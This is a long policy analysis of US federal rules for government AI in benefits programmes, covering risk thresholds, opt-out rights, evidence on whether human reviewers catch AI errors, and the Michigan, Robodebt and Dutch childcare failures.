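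The department measures accuracy for approved households separately, using a payment error rate that adds overpayments to underpayments. That rate rose from 7.36% in fiscal 2019 to 11.54% in fiscal 2022, according to APHSA's *Payment Error Rates*. The department linked the 2022 results partly to staff vacancies of up to 25% at state agencies (USDA Food and Nutrition Service). If understaffing caused many of the errors, hiring might reduce them as much as AI would.

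A tool could also improve one of these rates while making the other worse. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, gives the extreme example of a state that refuses every eligible household, which would make no payment errors because it would make no payments, but all of its refusals would be wrong. States face penalties for persistently high payment error rates, and in 2018 Congress ended the bonuses for good performance. A state therefore has a financial reason to prefer software that prevents overpayments, even if that software wrongly refuses more people. An agency that compares AI with its existing process should count both kinds of error.

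The signatories also write that states paid unemployment insurance benefits on time for 97% of applications before the pandemic, and for less than 60% once claims surged. They link to a CNBC report from January 2023 but do not define "on time." The Department of Labor's usual measure is the share of first payments that states make within 14 or 21 days of the end of the first week for which a person can be paid. If the figures use that measure, they cover only people who eventually received money, not everyone who applied. The figures also don't measure whether states made the right decisions or paid the right amounts.

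These figures show that the system could not cope with a sudden surge. They are weaker evidence that it works badly in normal times, since 97% is a good result. Faster document processing might have helped during the pandemic, but so might spare staff or simpler rules.

The premise is therefore a sound warning against treating human decisions as a gold standard. It does not show that a particular AI tool would do better, and Pahlka conceded in her testimony that poor use of AI could make a bad situation worse. Real-world testing, which the signatories support, is the right response because it lets an agency compare the tool with its current process on similar cases.

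The signatories would let agencies use an AI tool with unequal results if it reduced existing disparities. Upturn's comment argues that developers can almost always find another model that is equally accurate but less discriminatory, and that agencies should have to look for one. The two positions are compatible, because an agency could first search for the fairest model that performs well, then ask whether that model improves on its current practice.

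### The case for broad coverage

In comments filed on 5 December 2023, four civil-society groups told OMB to keep the draft's broad scope or widen it. They were not responding to the letter, but they dispute most of its premises.

The ACLU and CDT, a technology policy non-profit, drew a different conclusion from the variety of government programmes. The ACLU argued that AI affects people in so many ways that only a broad definition could protect them. It defended the presumptions because they reduce the harm to individuals when an agency misapplies the definition. CDT (2023) wanted OMB to keep everything on the list. It warned that "people fail to recognize high-risk AI uses" and cited a study in which graduate-level computer scientists misjudged who was at risk from a system and why. If experts miss such risks, programme staff probably will too. This is a good reason to require some analysis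 of every tool that might affect a benefit, but a weaker reason to require every safeguard before anyone has done that analysis.

The sharpest disagreement was about assistive tools. The signatories listed document summaries among the lower-level uses that should not trigger the full set of practices. *Response to the Request for Comments on OMB's Advancing Governance, Innovation* (2023), from the research institute Data & Society, asked OMB to add AI that summarises doctors' notes or analyses health records to the presumed list. It also asked OMB to keep AI that influences outcomes on the list, since "a human is often in the loop" when officials make decisions that affect rights. The ACLU gave the example of a model that assigns college students a risk score. Advisers make the decisions, but the score can shape their view of a student's prospects before they meet the student.

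Data & Society and the ACLU have the stronger argument about summaries, because an examiner cannot weigh evidence that the software left out. The signatories' argument is stronger for most character recognition, where the original page stays in the file and errors are usually small.

The use of existing appeals was less contentious. The signatories did not want agencies to build a separate appeal process for AI, though they accepted that reviewers might need protection against relying too heavily on the AI's first answer. OMB agreed that agencies could use and expand the appeals they already had. But an appeal comes too late for some people. The ACLU pointed out that a job applicant with a disability cannot ask for an adjustment to an automated assessment if the employer mentions the AI only after rejecting them. The signatories also noted that individual appeals are poor at correcting systematic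 errors. Agencies with existing appeals therefore have reason not to build new ones, but they still need to test and monitor their AI.

The groups also disputed how much work extra process would create. Data & Society argued that the presumed list would save agencies work because OMB had, in effect, "already conducted the risk assessment on their behalf." Upturn considered testing for discrimination a modest burden, since developers compare several models anyway. Consultation can also prevent serious mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials used a tool to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The tool predicted whether the county would remove a child from the home, not whether anyone would harm the child. The ACLU cites a study in which call screeners objected to this. Asking them early would have taken far less time than a formal rulemaking. The ACLU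 did accept that too much reporting on which systems count as AI could overburden agencies and OMB.

The groups feared the opposite of what the signatories predicted about exemptions. Upturn warned that the exception "would swallow the rule" if Chief AI Officers took a broad view of what impedes critical operations. CDT wanted a strong presumption against waivers, and Data & Society wanted them allowed only as a last resort and never for six of the practices, including impact assessments, real-world testing and monitoring.

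Both fears are plausible. An official who worries about blame may apply every safeguard to a harmless tool, while an official facing a deadline may exempt a dangerous tool. Later experience partly supports each side. Agencies cleared 110 presumed high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories, but the federal personnel office found that agencies were often too quick to label hiring tools high-impact.

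### Why OMB declined tiers

Some commenters asked OMB to replace its structure with risk levels such as high, limited and low, as in the EU's AI Act. OMB declined in March 2024, calling its own method "a more streamlined approach" because it had already analysed which uses met a presumptive high-risk threshold. Its reply does not name the commenters, though Adi had praised the EU's tiered approach.

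A single threshold is simpler because an agency makes only one classification for each use, while every further tier adds a boundary that officials can misunderstand or dispute. But in its answer, OMB explains only how it identifies high-risk uses, not why all of them should carry the same duties. OMB had rejected uniform notice and an exhaustive list because government decisions and their risks vary so much. The same reasoning would support graded duties, which Canada's government was already using.

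CDT suggested a smaller step, in which OMB would work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology on a standard for impact assessments "based on the level of risk presented." The institute already sorts federal information systems into low, moderate and high security impact. Under CDT's proposal, OMB could have kept its single threshold while varying how demanding the assessment was.

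### Raising a threshold and creating tiers

The signatories asked for "a clear mandate to tailor procedures to risks," but they did not propose a set of tiers. Their main edits would have raised the threshold, and OMB did raise it by adopting the phrase "a principal basis." Under a higher threshold, some tools that would have been subject to every safeguard are subject to none. Tiers would let an agency keep the less burdensome safeguards for those tools.

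Suppose we add a third tool to the earlier calculation, software that summarises medical evidence and causes 200 wrongful refusals a year, for a total harm of $4 million. Checking every file would prevent $2 million of this harm but cost $3 million. The sample test would prevent $1.6 million and cost $20,000. If the two safeguards work independently, using both would prevent 70% of errors. The table gives the harm prevented minus the cost of the safeguards.

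| Rule | Character recognition | Evidence summary | Eligibility model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: both safeguards for all three | −$2.95 million | −$0.22 million | $24.98 million | $21.81 million |
| High threshold: both for the model, none for the others | $0 | $0 | $24.98 million | $24.98 million |
| Tiers: both for the model, the sample test for the others | $0.02 million | $1.58 million | $24.98 million | $26.58 million |

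Raising the threshold gains about $3.2 million, mostly by exempting character recognition from the file check. Using tiers gains another $1.6 million, almost all of it from testing the evidence summary. These numbers support both the signatories' view that the low threshold was wasteful and Data & Society's view that exempting summaries would be a mistake.

Tiers also limit the damage when an agency puts a tool in the wrong category. Suppose officials convince themselves that the eligibility model only assists examiners. Under the high threshold, the model would lose both safeguards, and the agency would forgo the full $24.98 million in net benefits. Under tiers, the agency would still have to run the sample test, so the mistake would cost $9 million. The agency might also discover the 2,000 wrongful refusals through the test and move the model to a higher tier. This advantage depends on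 the lowest tier including a real test. If it required only an inventory entry, a misclassified tool would be almost as poorly controlled as an exempt one.

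## Opt-out rights and their cost to programmes

An agency pays for most safeguards once per tool. Testing the software or writing an impact assessment costs much the same whether the tool handles a thousand claims or a million. An opt-out costs money each time someone uses it, because a member of staff must do by hand what the software does for everyone else. Replacing a face scan at a counter may take a minute of staff time, while replacing software that searches a 1,000-page medical file may take two working days. The same opt-out rule can therefore be much more expensive in some programmes than in others. OMB required opt-outs for rights-impacting AI in March 2024, with exceptions, and dropped the requirement a year later.

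### Opt-outs, appeals and fallbacks

Opt-outs, appeals and fallbacks all bring in a person, but at different moments. Suppose a benefits agency uses face recognition to check applicants' identities.

| | When it applies | What sets it off | In the identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Before the agency uses the AI | The applicant's choice, with no need to show an error | The applicant shows a clerk a passport instead of facing the camera |
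| Appeal | After the decision | The applicant's objection to the result | An official reconsiders a claim that the agency refused after a failed match |
| Fallback | When the system fails | The failure itself | A clerk takes over because the camera is broken |

Applicants can opt out only if they know that the agency is about to use AI, but they can appeal knowing only that it refused them, although they can argue better if they also know what the software did. A fallback works only if somebody notices the failure. A broken camera is obvious, but an examiner may not realise that a summary has left out a surgeon's note.

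Staff also need the authority to overrule the system. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, a chapter of the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, describes a patient whose hospital refused her pain medication because its software had confused her records with her dog's. Even after she found the cause, her doctors were afraid to override the software.

### How the opt-out became a federal requirement

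The Blueprint proposed that people be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate." This depended on what people could reasonably expect in the context, with a focus on access and on preventing especially harmful effects. The human alternative had to be prompt, and nobody should be worse off for choosing it.

The White House wanted the availability of appeals and fallbacks, including staffing, to be proportionate to a system's potential effect on people's rights, with greater availability for systems that had more control over outcomes or contributed to high-stakes decisions. It did not apply the same scale to opt-outs.

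The Blueprint was not binding. OMB's 2023 draft made the opt-out one of the minimum practices for rights-impacting AI, which CDT welcomed. In its reply to comments, OMB wrote that it had clarified the requirement. The final memorandum, M-24-10, set these terms:

- **The duty.** Agencies had to offer a convenient, prominent and accessible way to choose a human alternative, "where practicable" and consistent with other law and policy.
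- **Where it mattered most.** OMB considered an opt-out especially critical if people reasonably expected an alternative, or if the lack of one would limit access to a service or cause unwarranted harm.
- **Exceptions.** Agencies did not have to offer one for AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation.
- **Waivers.** A Chief AI Officer could waive the opt-out by showing that the human alternative would be less fair, or that an opt-out would cause the agency "undue hardship."

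The hardship ground made the opt-out easier to waive than other practices, since a shortage of clerks might count as undue hardship without impeding critical operations. The definitions in OMB's memorandum did not include "practicable" or "undue hardship", so each agency could decide for itself what counted as either.

The fraud exception is easy to defend, since people committing fraud would be the most likely to opt out of a fraud check. It would also have covered one of the Blueprint's own examples, an unemployment insurance system that wrongly flagged people for fraud. Some had wages withheld with no chance to explain themselves to a person. But they needed notice and a quick human review more than an opt-out. M-24-10 required both for fraud findings, though it required the review only where practicable.

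The word "solely" also limited the exception. An agency could not easily rely on it for a face scan that controls access to a benefits account, because the scan does more than prevent fraud. OMB added that other federal guidance might require an opt-out for biometric identity checks, and that M-24-10 would not override that guidance.

### What remained after April 2025

OMB dropped the opt-out from M-25-21 but kept appeals and fail-safes. A fail-safe limits the damage when software goes wrong, for example by stopping automatic refusals, but it does not necessarily give the claimant a person to talk to.

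People still have a choice only in pilots, and only "when possible." A claimant might be able to refuse a tool while an agency tests it in one office, but not after the agency adopts it nationwide. This makes some sense because consent partly makes up for the safeguards that agencies can skip in a pilot. But the adopted tool affects far more people, and some may have good reasons to avoid it.

Agencies may still offer opt-outs voluntarily. The White House noted in 2022 that the law could require a human alternative in some cases, for example as a reasonable accommodation for someone with a disability.

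### Why critics thought opt-outs would damage programmes

Stanford RegLab's 2023 letter objected to opt-outs from AI that sits "layers within the internal process of the agency," such as character recognition and document summaries. Removing such a tool for one claimant could be technically infeasible, and someone would have to do the work by hand. Many programmes also have appeals already, so claimants can reach a human reviewer without opting out of the AI.

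The signatories write, as an example, that it would be absurd to let people opt out of digit recognition when they post a letter. They date the technology to 1965, which is right for printed addresses, but machines could not read handwriting reliably until decades later. An opted-out letter would travel in the same trays as everyone else's, so staff would have to pull it out at each sorting stage.

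The signatories call this an extreme example, and it illustrates the breadth of the draft more than it does opt-outs in general. Under the final text, reading a postcode would rarely significantly affect anyone's rights, and an opt-out would not be practicable. Staff read the addresses that machines cannot, which gives the Postal Service the fallback it needs.

In the letter's tax example, RegLab dates an IRS backlog of 10.2 million paper returns to 2023 but links to a Washington Post article from 2022, so the figure is older than the wording suggests. Manual typing was also not the only cause of the backlog, because the IRS had closed processing centres early in the pandemic.

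The backlog also arose without any opt-out, because the IRS was not using digit recognition on those returns. If it had adopted the technology and let taxpayers opt out, staff would have had fewer returns to type. Even if every taxpayer had opted out, the IRS would have been no worse off, provided it had kept its typists. The example shows that manual work is slow. Opt-outs become dangerous when an agency automates a task, cuts the staff who did it, and then has to do much of it by hand again.

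### When a backlog starts to grow

A simple queue shows how many opt-outs an office can absorb. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week. An examiner spends one hour on a claim with an AI tool and three hours without it. The office has 40 examiners with 30 hours each for claims, or 1,200 hours a week. If *p* is the share of claimants who opt out, then:

hours needed = 1,000 × [(1 − p) × 1 + p × 3] = 1,000 × (1 + 2p)

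With no opt-outs, the office needs 1,000 hours a week and has 200 to spare. Each opt-out takes two extra hours, so the office can handle 100 opt-outs a week. The backlog starts to grow when more than 10% of claimants opt out. In a real office, waits would get longer before that point, because claims arrive unevenly and staff fall ill.

Who waits depends on how the office organises the work. It could keep one queue and handle claims in the order they arrive, or it could assign four examiners to a separate manual line, which would complete 40 claims a week, and have the other 36 examiners work with the tool. The table shows the situation after a year for someone who has just joined a queue.

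| Opt-out rate | Hours needed a week | One shared queue | Separate manual line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,080 | No growing backlog | No growing backlog |
| 8% | 1,160 | No growing backlog | 2,080 claims, a wait of 52 weeks |
| 10% | 1,200 | At the limit | 3,120 claims, a wait of 78 weeks |
| 15% | 1,300 | 4,000 claims, a wait of just over 4 weeks | 5,720 claims, a wait of 143 weeks |

When 15% opt out, everyone in the shared queue waits longer, including the 85% who were happy with the tool. This is the harm to other claimants that RegLab feared. The separate line protects them, but people who opt out wait almost three years. When 8% opt out, the office has enough staff overall, but the manual line still builds up a year's backlog because the office assigns too few examiners to it. Such delays could deter people from opting out, and an agency could then report that hardly anyone wants to.

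The office in this example could solve the problem by hiring four more examiners, since it needs 44 instead of 40 at an opt-out rate of 15%. It would need 100 without the tool, so the opt-outs use up only a small part of the saving. But an office that had cut its staff to 35 could not handle an opt-out rate above 2.5%. The effect of opt-outs therefore depends heavily on how much of the expected saving the agency has already taken by cutting staff.

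The result is much worse for tools used deep in the process. Suppose an opt-out meant an examiner had to read a 1,000-page medical file without search or summaries, at a minute a page. Each one would add almost 17 hours, and the backlog would start to grow once 1.2% of claimants, or 12 a week, opted out. RegLab's objection is strong for a tool like this but weak for a face scan. If 15% of claimants declined a scan and a clerk spent five minutes on each, the office would need only 12.5 extra hours a week.

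### How many people would opt out

The US dispute has involved almost no measurements. Neither RegLab's letter nor OMB's reply includes an estimate of how many people would opt out. Without one, nobody can tell whether a real programme would fall in the 4% row of the table or the 15% row.

The White House had anticipated this problem in 2022, when it wanted regular public reports on who chose the human alternative, how much extra burden they faced, and the average and longest waits for human consideration. M-24-10's opt-out provision did not require agencies to count or time opt-outs. The provision was also in force for only about four months.

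Airports would be a good place to collect this evidence because so many people pass through the same check. When OMB issued the 2024 policy, a report carried by Nordot cited airline travellers as an example of people who would be able to opt out. Even a reliable airport figure would not transfer easily to benefits, because a traveller who declines a face scan can show a passport and lose a few moments, while a claimant who declines an evidence tool might wait months for money. The opt-out rate at airports would also be hard to interpret if travellers did not notice the sign or worried about annoying an officer.

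Europe has longer experience with a related right, but that experience does not fill the gap. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, traces the right to a French law of 1978 and the 1995 EU directive that preceded Article 22. He finds that these laws had little practical effect, and that only one German decision seems to have touched on the directive's version. That could mean few people wanted a human decision, or few knew they could ask for one.

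### What an opt-out can do that an appeal cannot

The best argument for opt-outs is that some people cannot get through the automated system at all. Colorado required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone. According to the White House, no human alternative was readily available, and many people lost access to benefits as a result. An appeal would not have helped applicants without a smartphone, because they could not get far enough to receive a decision.

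Some systems also work less well for particular groups. Software that compares the signature on a postal ballot with the one on file is less likely to work for voters who have disabilities, hyphenated names or a new surname. At least 24 states provide a fallback by letting voters correct the problem after a mismatch. This suits elections because officials know which ballots the software has rejected and can contact those voters. An opt-out would suit someone who already knows that a system fails for them, such as a person whose facial injury repeatedly causes face scans to fail.

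Other arguments for opt-outs apply even when automated decisions contain no errors. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, a disability examiner might give weight to a claimant's account of a bad week, which no field on a form records. But an opt-out provides this benefit only if the examiner has time to listen, and an examiner with too many manual cases may not.

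An opt-out also gives agencies a reason to keep staff who know how to do the work without AI. If an AI supplier fails or an agency discovers a serious fault, those staff can keep at least part of the programme running. The agency pays for this backup even in years when nothing goes wrong. It could maintain the same backup without an opt-out by having examiners decide some claims without the tool every week.

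### Huq's case against a general right

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision and finds that none supports a general one:

1. **Accuracy.** People might make fewer mistakes than machines. Huq replies that machine-learning tools often make fewer errors overall, and that their errors may be easier to find and fix.
2. **Participation.** People have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in giving and hearing reasons. Huq answers that human procedures can be just as baffling to an ordinary person.
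3. **The quality of the decision.** A machine may not consider the individual or explain itself. But officials also make many important decisions without giving reasons, such as stopping someone in the street.
4. **Effects on society.** Machine decisions may shift power in ways that harm people beyond the individual case. Huq does not think this justifies a general right either.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Calibration usually means that predictions match results, so about 70 of every 100 people with a 70% score turn out as predicted. Huq's version also includes due process, privacy and equality. He would not let machines decide where nothing measurable tracks the quality in question, as may be true of performance in some jobs, or where the decision calls for moral judgment.

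One of Huq's examples shows how a human alternative can harm the people who want it. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment. The city's success rate then fell far below the tool's.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, supports Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He suggests that many people would prefer an automated system to officials who treat them perfunctorily or keep them waiting for years. He also quotes Huq's reply to the argument from dignity, that standing before a powerful stranger who judges your failings can be humiliating, and a machine may spare you that. This is plausible for some claimants, but others will feel the opposite. That difference is a reason to offer an opt-out wherever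 it is cheap, so that each person can choose.

Solove and Matsumi partly agree with Huq, who also excludes morally charged judgments, but they disagree with him about how many government decisions require such judgments. Deciding whether it would be unfair to make a poor family repay an overpayment does, while checking whether an applicant's income is below a limit does not seem to.

Huq's argument is weakest for the period before an agency has fixed its tool. He describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She was cleared only when one conscientious official looked into the result. A better background check would have prevented the mistake, but Taylor needed a home before anyone could improve the check. Huq's proposed right also depends on someone checking that the machine is well calibrated,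 and US agencies have published little evidence of such checks. An agency could offer an opt-out until it publishes test results for the groups most likely to have trouble with the tool.

### Narrower designs

Agencies can offer a narrower opt-out than the broad one in M-24-10. The table compares four designs for the office in the queue example, assuming the office refuses 600 claims a week and 10% of refused claimants ask for a fresh three-hour review.

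| Design | Extra staff time a week | Whom it helps most | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out from the whole tool, used by 10% | 200 hours | People who distrust the tool or know it fails for them | People who do not know about the tool |
| Opt-out from a face scan only, used by 15% | 12.5 hours | People whom the scan shuts out | Errors later in the process |
| Quick human appeal | 180 hours, or less if the office already offers one | People with a wrongful refusal | People who never get a decision or give up |
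| Audit of 20 random claims, decided again without AI | 60 hours | Everyone affected by a repeated error | One-off errors outside the sample |

The useful opt-out that burdens programmes least is one for AI that people deal with directly, such as identity checks and chatbots. Similarly, RegLab wanted agencies to consult outsiders about public-facing systems, but not about back-office tools such as character recognition and search. An opt-out for public-facing systems alone would have protected the Colorado applicants without affecting the mail.

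An opt-out also makes sense where AI issues a serious decision with no official involved, as with the state systems that set home-care hours. This could be expensive, because the agency may have no examiners left. But a person who stands to lose daily care has a strong claim to a human decision, and the agency should count the cost of providing one before it automates. The evidence summary belongs to neither group, since claimants never see it and an examiner signs the decision. Claimants would have to rely on appeals and audits to correct its mistakes.

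People who did not know about the AI until it harmed them can still appeal, but an appeal that takes months to be heard is not the quick human alternative they need. Appeals can also reduce overall accuracy. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. If reviewers raise those grades, the total number of errors goes up. Appeals also depend on reviewers spotting the software's mistakes, and Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) gives reason to doubt that they can.

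Audits do not rely on anyone complaining, but they need a representative sample of cases that officials decide without AI. Opt-out cases would not provide one, because people who opt out may have unusual claims or particular reasons to distrust the tool. If the office selected 20 claims at random each week, it would have 1,040 comparisons after a year. If the tool changed 8% of outcomes, about 83 comparisons should show a difference for that reason, on top of the ordinary disagreements between examiners. That is enough to look for a pattern, such as summaries that leave out surgeons' notes. The office would then have to reopen similar claims outside the sample, or the audit would help only future claimants.

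## Whether human review makes an AI tool safer

An agency that relies on appeals or audits to correct a tool's mistakes has to assume that reviewers will spot them. Agencies make the same assumption when they treat a tool as lower risk because an official issues the decision. The federal personnel office does this for hiring tools whose output an official independently reviews. Whether reviewers will spot the mistakes depends on how people use advice from software.

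Human reviewers can misuse an AI tool's advice in several ways. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. Algorithm aversion leads them to reject correct advice. Selective adherence means accepting advice that fits what they already believe and discounting advice that does not. For example, an examiner who suspects that young claimants exaggerate back pain might accept every "no match" result for people under 30 but double-check those for people over 60.

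Early experiments on public-sector decisions showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But they did find selective adherence, because participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. When the researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, they did not find selective adherence. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

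Dutch police officers behaved more like the earlier participants. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and explanations did not affect their trust. Such officers might correct a bad recommendation that seems odd to them, but they would also resist a good one that contradicts a prejudice.

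People may reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often. The percentages are shares of all trials, so the rates were higher among trials where the advice was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An agency therefore cannot assume that a result from one tool will apply to another.

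### Caseworkers with a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. The 31 who worked unaided got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question. The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy between 53% and 100% for each person. This group got 70% right on average, and those with the most accurate chatbots got 76%.

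Wrong suggestions, however, lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. The table breaks this down by difficulty. Its last column gives the share of suggestions that would have to be correct for the chatbot to help on balance. This share is the loss from a wrong suggestion divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a correct one.

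| Questions | Accuracy with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Even a poor chatbot would help caseworkers with hard questions, because they seldom knew the answers. Bad advice hurt them most on easy questions, which they could have answered alone, so the chatbot would have to be right about four times in five to help with those. This estimate is rough because only four questions were easy, but it should worry an agency that relies on its staff's expertise to catch mistakes.

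The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They ignored good advice too, getting only 65% of hard questions right when every suggestion was correct. The researchers had asked them not to look up the rules, which they could do in their ordinary work. The caseworkers also advise applicants rather than decide claims, so officials who know one programme in depth might do better.

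### Advice that reviewers can check

Reviewers do better when they can compare advice with its source. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool for the Los Angeles Superior Court, described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). The court reviews up to 30,000 requests a year for judgments against people who have not responded to a debt lawsuit. The tool checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the debt buyer sued within the time limit. For each recommendation, it quotes and links to the relevant passage in the court file.

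After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the tool and some without. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 26% less time on each requirement. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, but accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. The test provided weaker evidence on rare defects, because only six reviews in each group involved a debt buyer that had not properly proved it owned the debt. Each group missed half of them.

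The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's own attorneys have about four minutes for files that average 55 pages. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Human review without AI was already close to a formality in these cases, so the tool's advantage over it might be larger than the experiment found. The advantage could also be smaller if attorneys with four minutes stopped opening the linked passages.

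### The unemployment trial in Colorado

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of Stanford RegLab's trial with the US Department of Labor. Three of its authors signed RegLab's 2023 letter. The trial involved eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The AI tool suggested topics to ask claimants and employers about, then drafted the questions. It did not recommend whether to pay a claim.

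Eight officials worked on 200 past claims, alternating weeks with and without the tool. All of them found it useful, but it saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Quality-control staff compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them, and showed no clear preference. The tool may have helped weaker writers. Two officials said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and their questionnaires improved markedly.

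The officials edited or replaced the AI's draft 78% of the time, and quality-control staff strongly preferred the edited versions to the raw ones. This is good evidence against automation bias in drafting, but we can infer little from it about recommendations to refuse a claim, because a wrong recommendation may look reasonable, while a badly worded question is easy to spot.

Tests of human review may overstate how well it works in everyday use. In the trial, questionnaires that officials wrote without AI were better than those the agency had originally sent for the same claims. The participants may have been more experienced than their colleagues, but they also had no backlog and knew that someone would judge their work. This is consistent with the disability task force's warning that staff may check less carefully once testing is over.

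### A score that helped protect children

The strongest evidence that officials can use AI well comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years.

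Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose team had access to the score, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. Social workers did not simply follow the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Notes from their discussions suggest they spent less effort searching for a family's history and more on what had changed since the last report. The researchers estimate that teams with the score also did better than the score would have done alone.

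Like the Allegheny County tool, the score predicted removal from home rather than harm. The teams had information the software lacked, and they discussed each case together. Neither is true of an examiner who works alone and sees only a summary. The findings on race are less certain because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

People can sometimes recognise wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child maltreatment hotline where a fault made the software display incorrect scores. Call screeners were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even when overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. The paper also cites earlier research in which time pressure tended to increase reliance on software and accountability reduced automation bias.

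### Discrimination and effort

Human review did much less to prevent discrimination in an experiment by European Commission researchers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some decided without AI, while others had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

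In one study, researchers told participants whether their AI model was fair or could lead them to discriminate, but participants followed both kinds equally often. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the model. Review by an official is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model itself for unequal results.

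Advice can also change how hard officials work on a case. In 2013 and 2014, an employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg predicted how long each job seeker would be out of work. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, followed 3,183 job seekers and their 86 caseworkers. The caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their cases. They gave more attention to people predicted to be out of work for a short time, although the service wanted them to give more help to those at risk of long unemployment.

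Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting their reputations. If the software predicts that someone will find work in two months and it takes six, a supervisor may blame the caseworker. If the software predicted a year, nobody will. Although the caseworkers were free to decide at every step, an accurate prediction still led them to give help to the wrong people.

A better tool can even lead to worse decisions. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters with higher-quality AI assessed job applicants less accurately than those with lower-quality AI. This doesn't always happen. Gosciak and colleagues found that better chatbots led to better answers in Los Angeles. But an agency that upgrades its software should still retest its reviewers as well as the model.

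### Michigan, Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Three well-known failures in benefits administration differed in how much the software decided, and only one of them clearly involved AI.

In 2013, Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system that relied largely on preset rules to detect unemployment fraud. If a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire and could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. Magesh and colleagues recount that the state falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

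The state agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings made entirely by computer were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates does not measure how much they helped.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income in tax records by 26, then compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the second half. The scheme would assign them A$500 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and the government would demand repayment of benefits for those weeks. People then had to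 prove such debts wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." Some people had successfully challenged their debts years earlier. In 2017, a tribunal member ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method, so the ruling helped only the person who brought the case.

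From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used nationality as an indicator, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International, the reviewing official received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. Without that explanation, a reviewer has a reason to look for fraud but no way to notice that the score is unfair.

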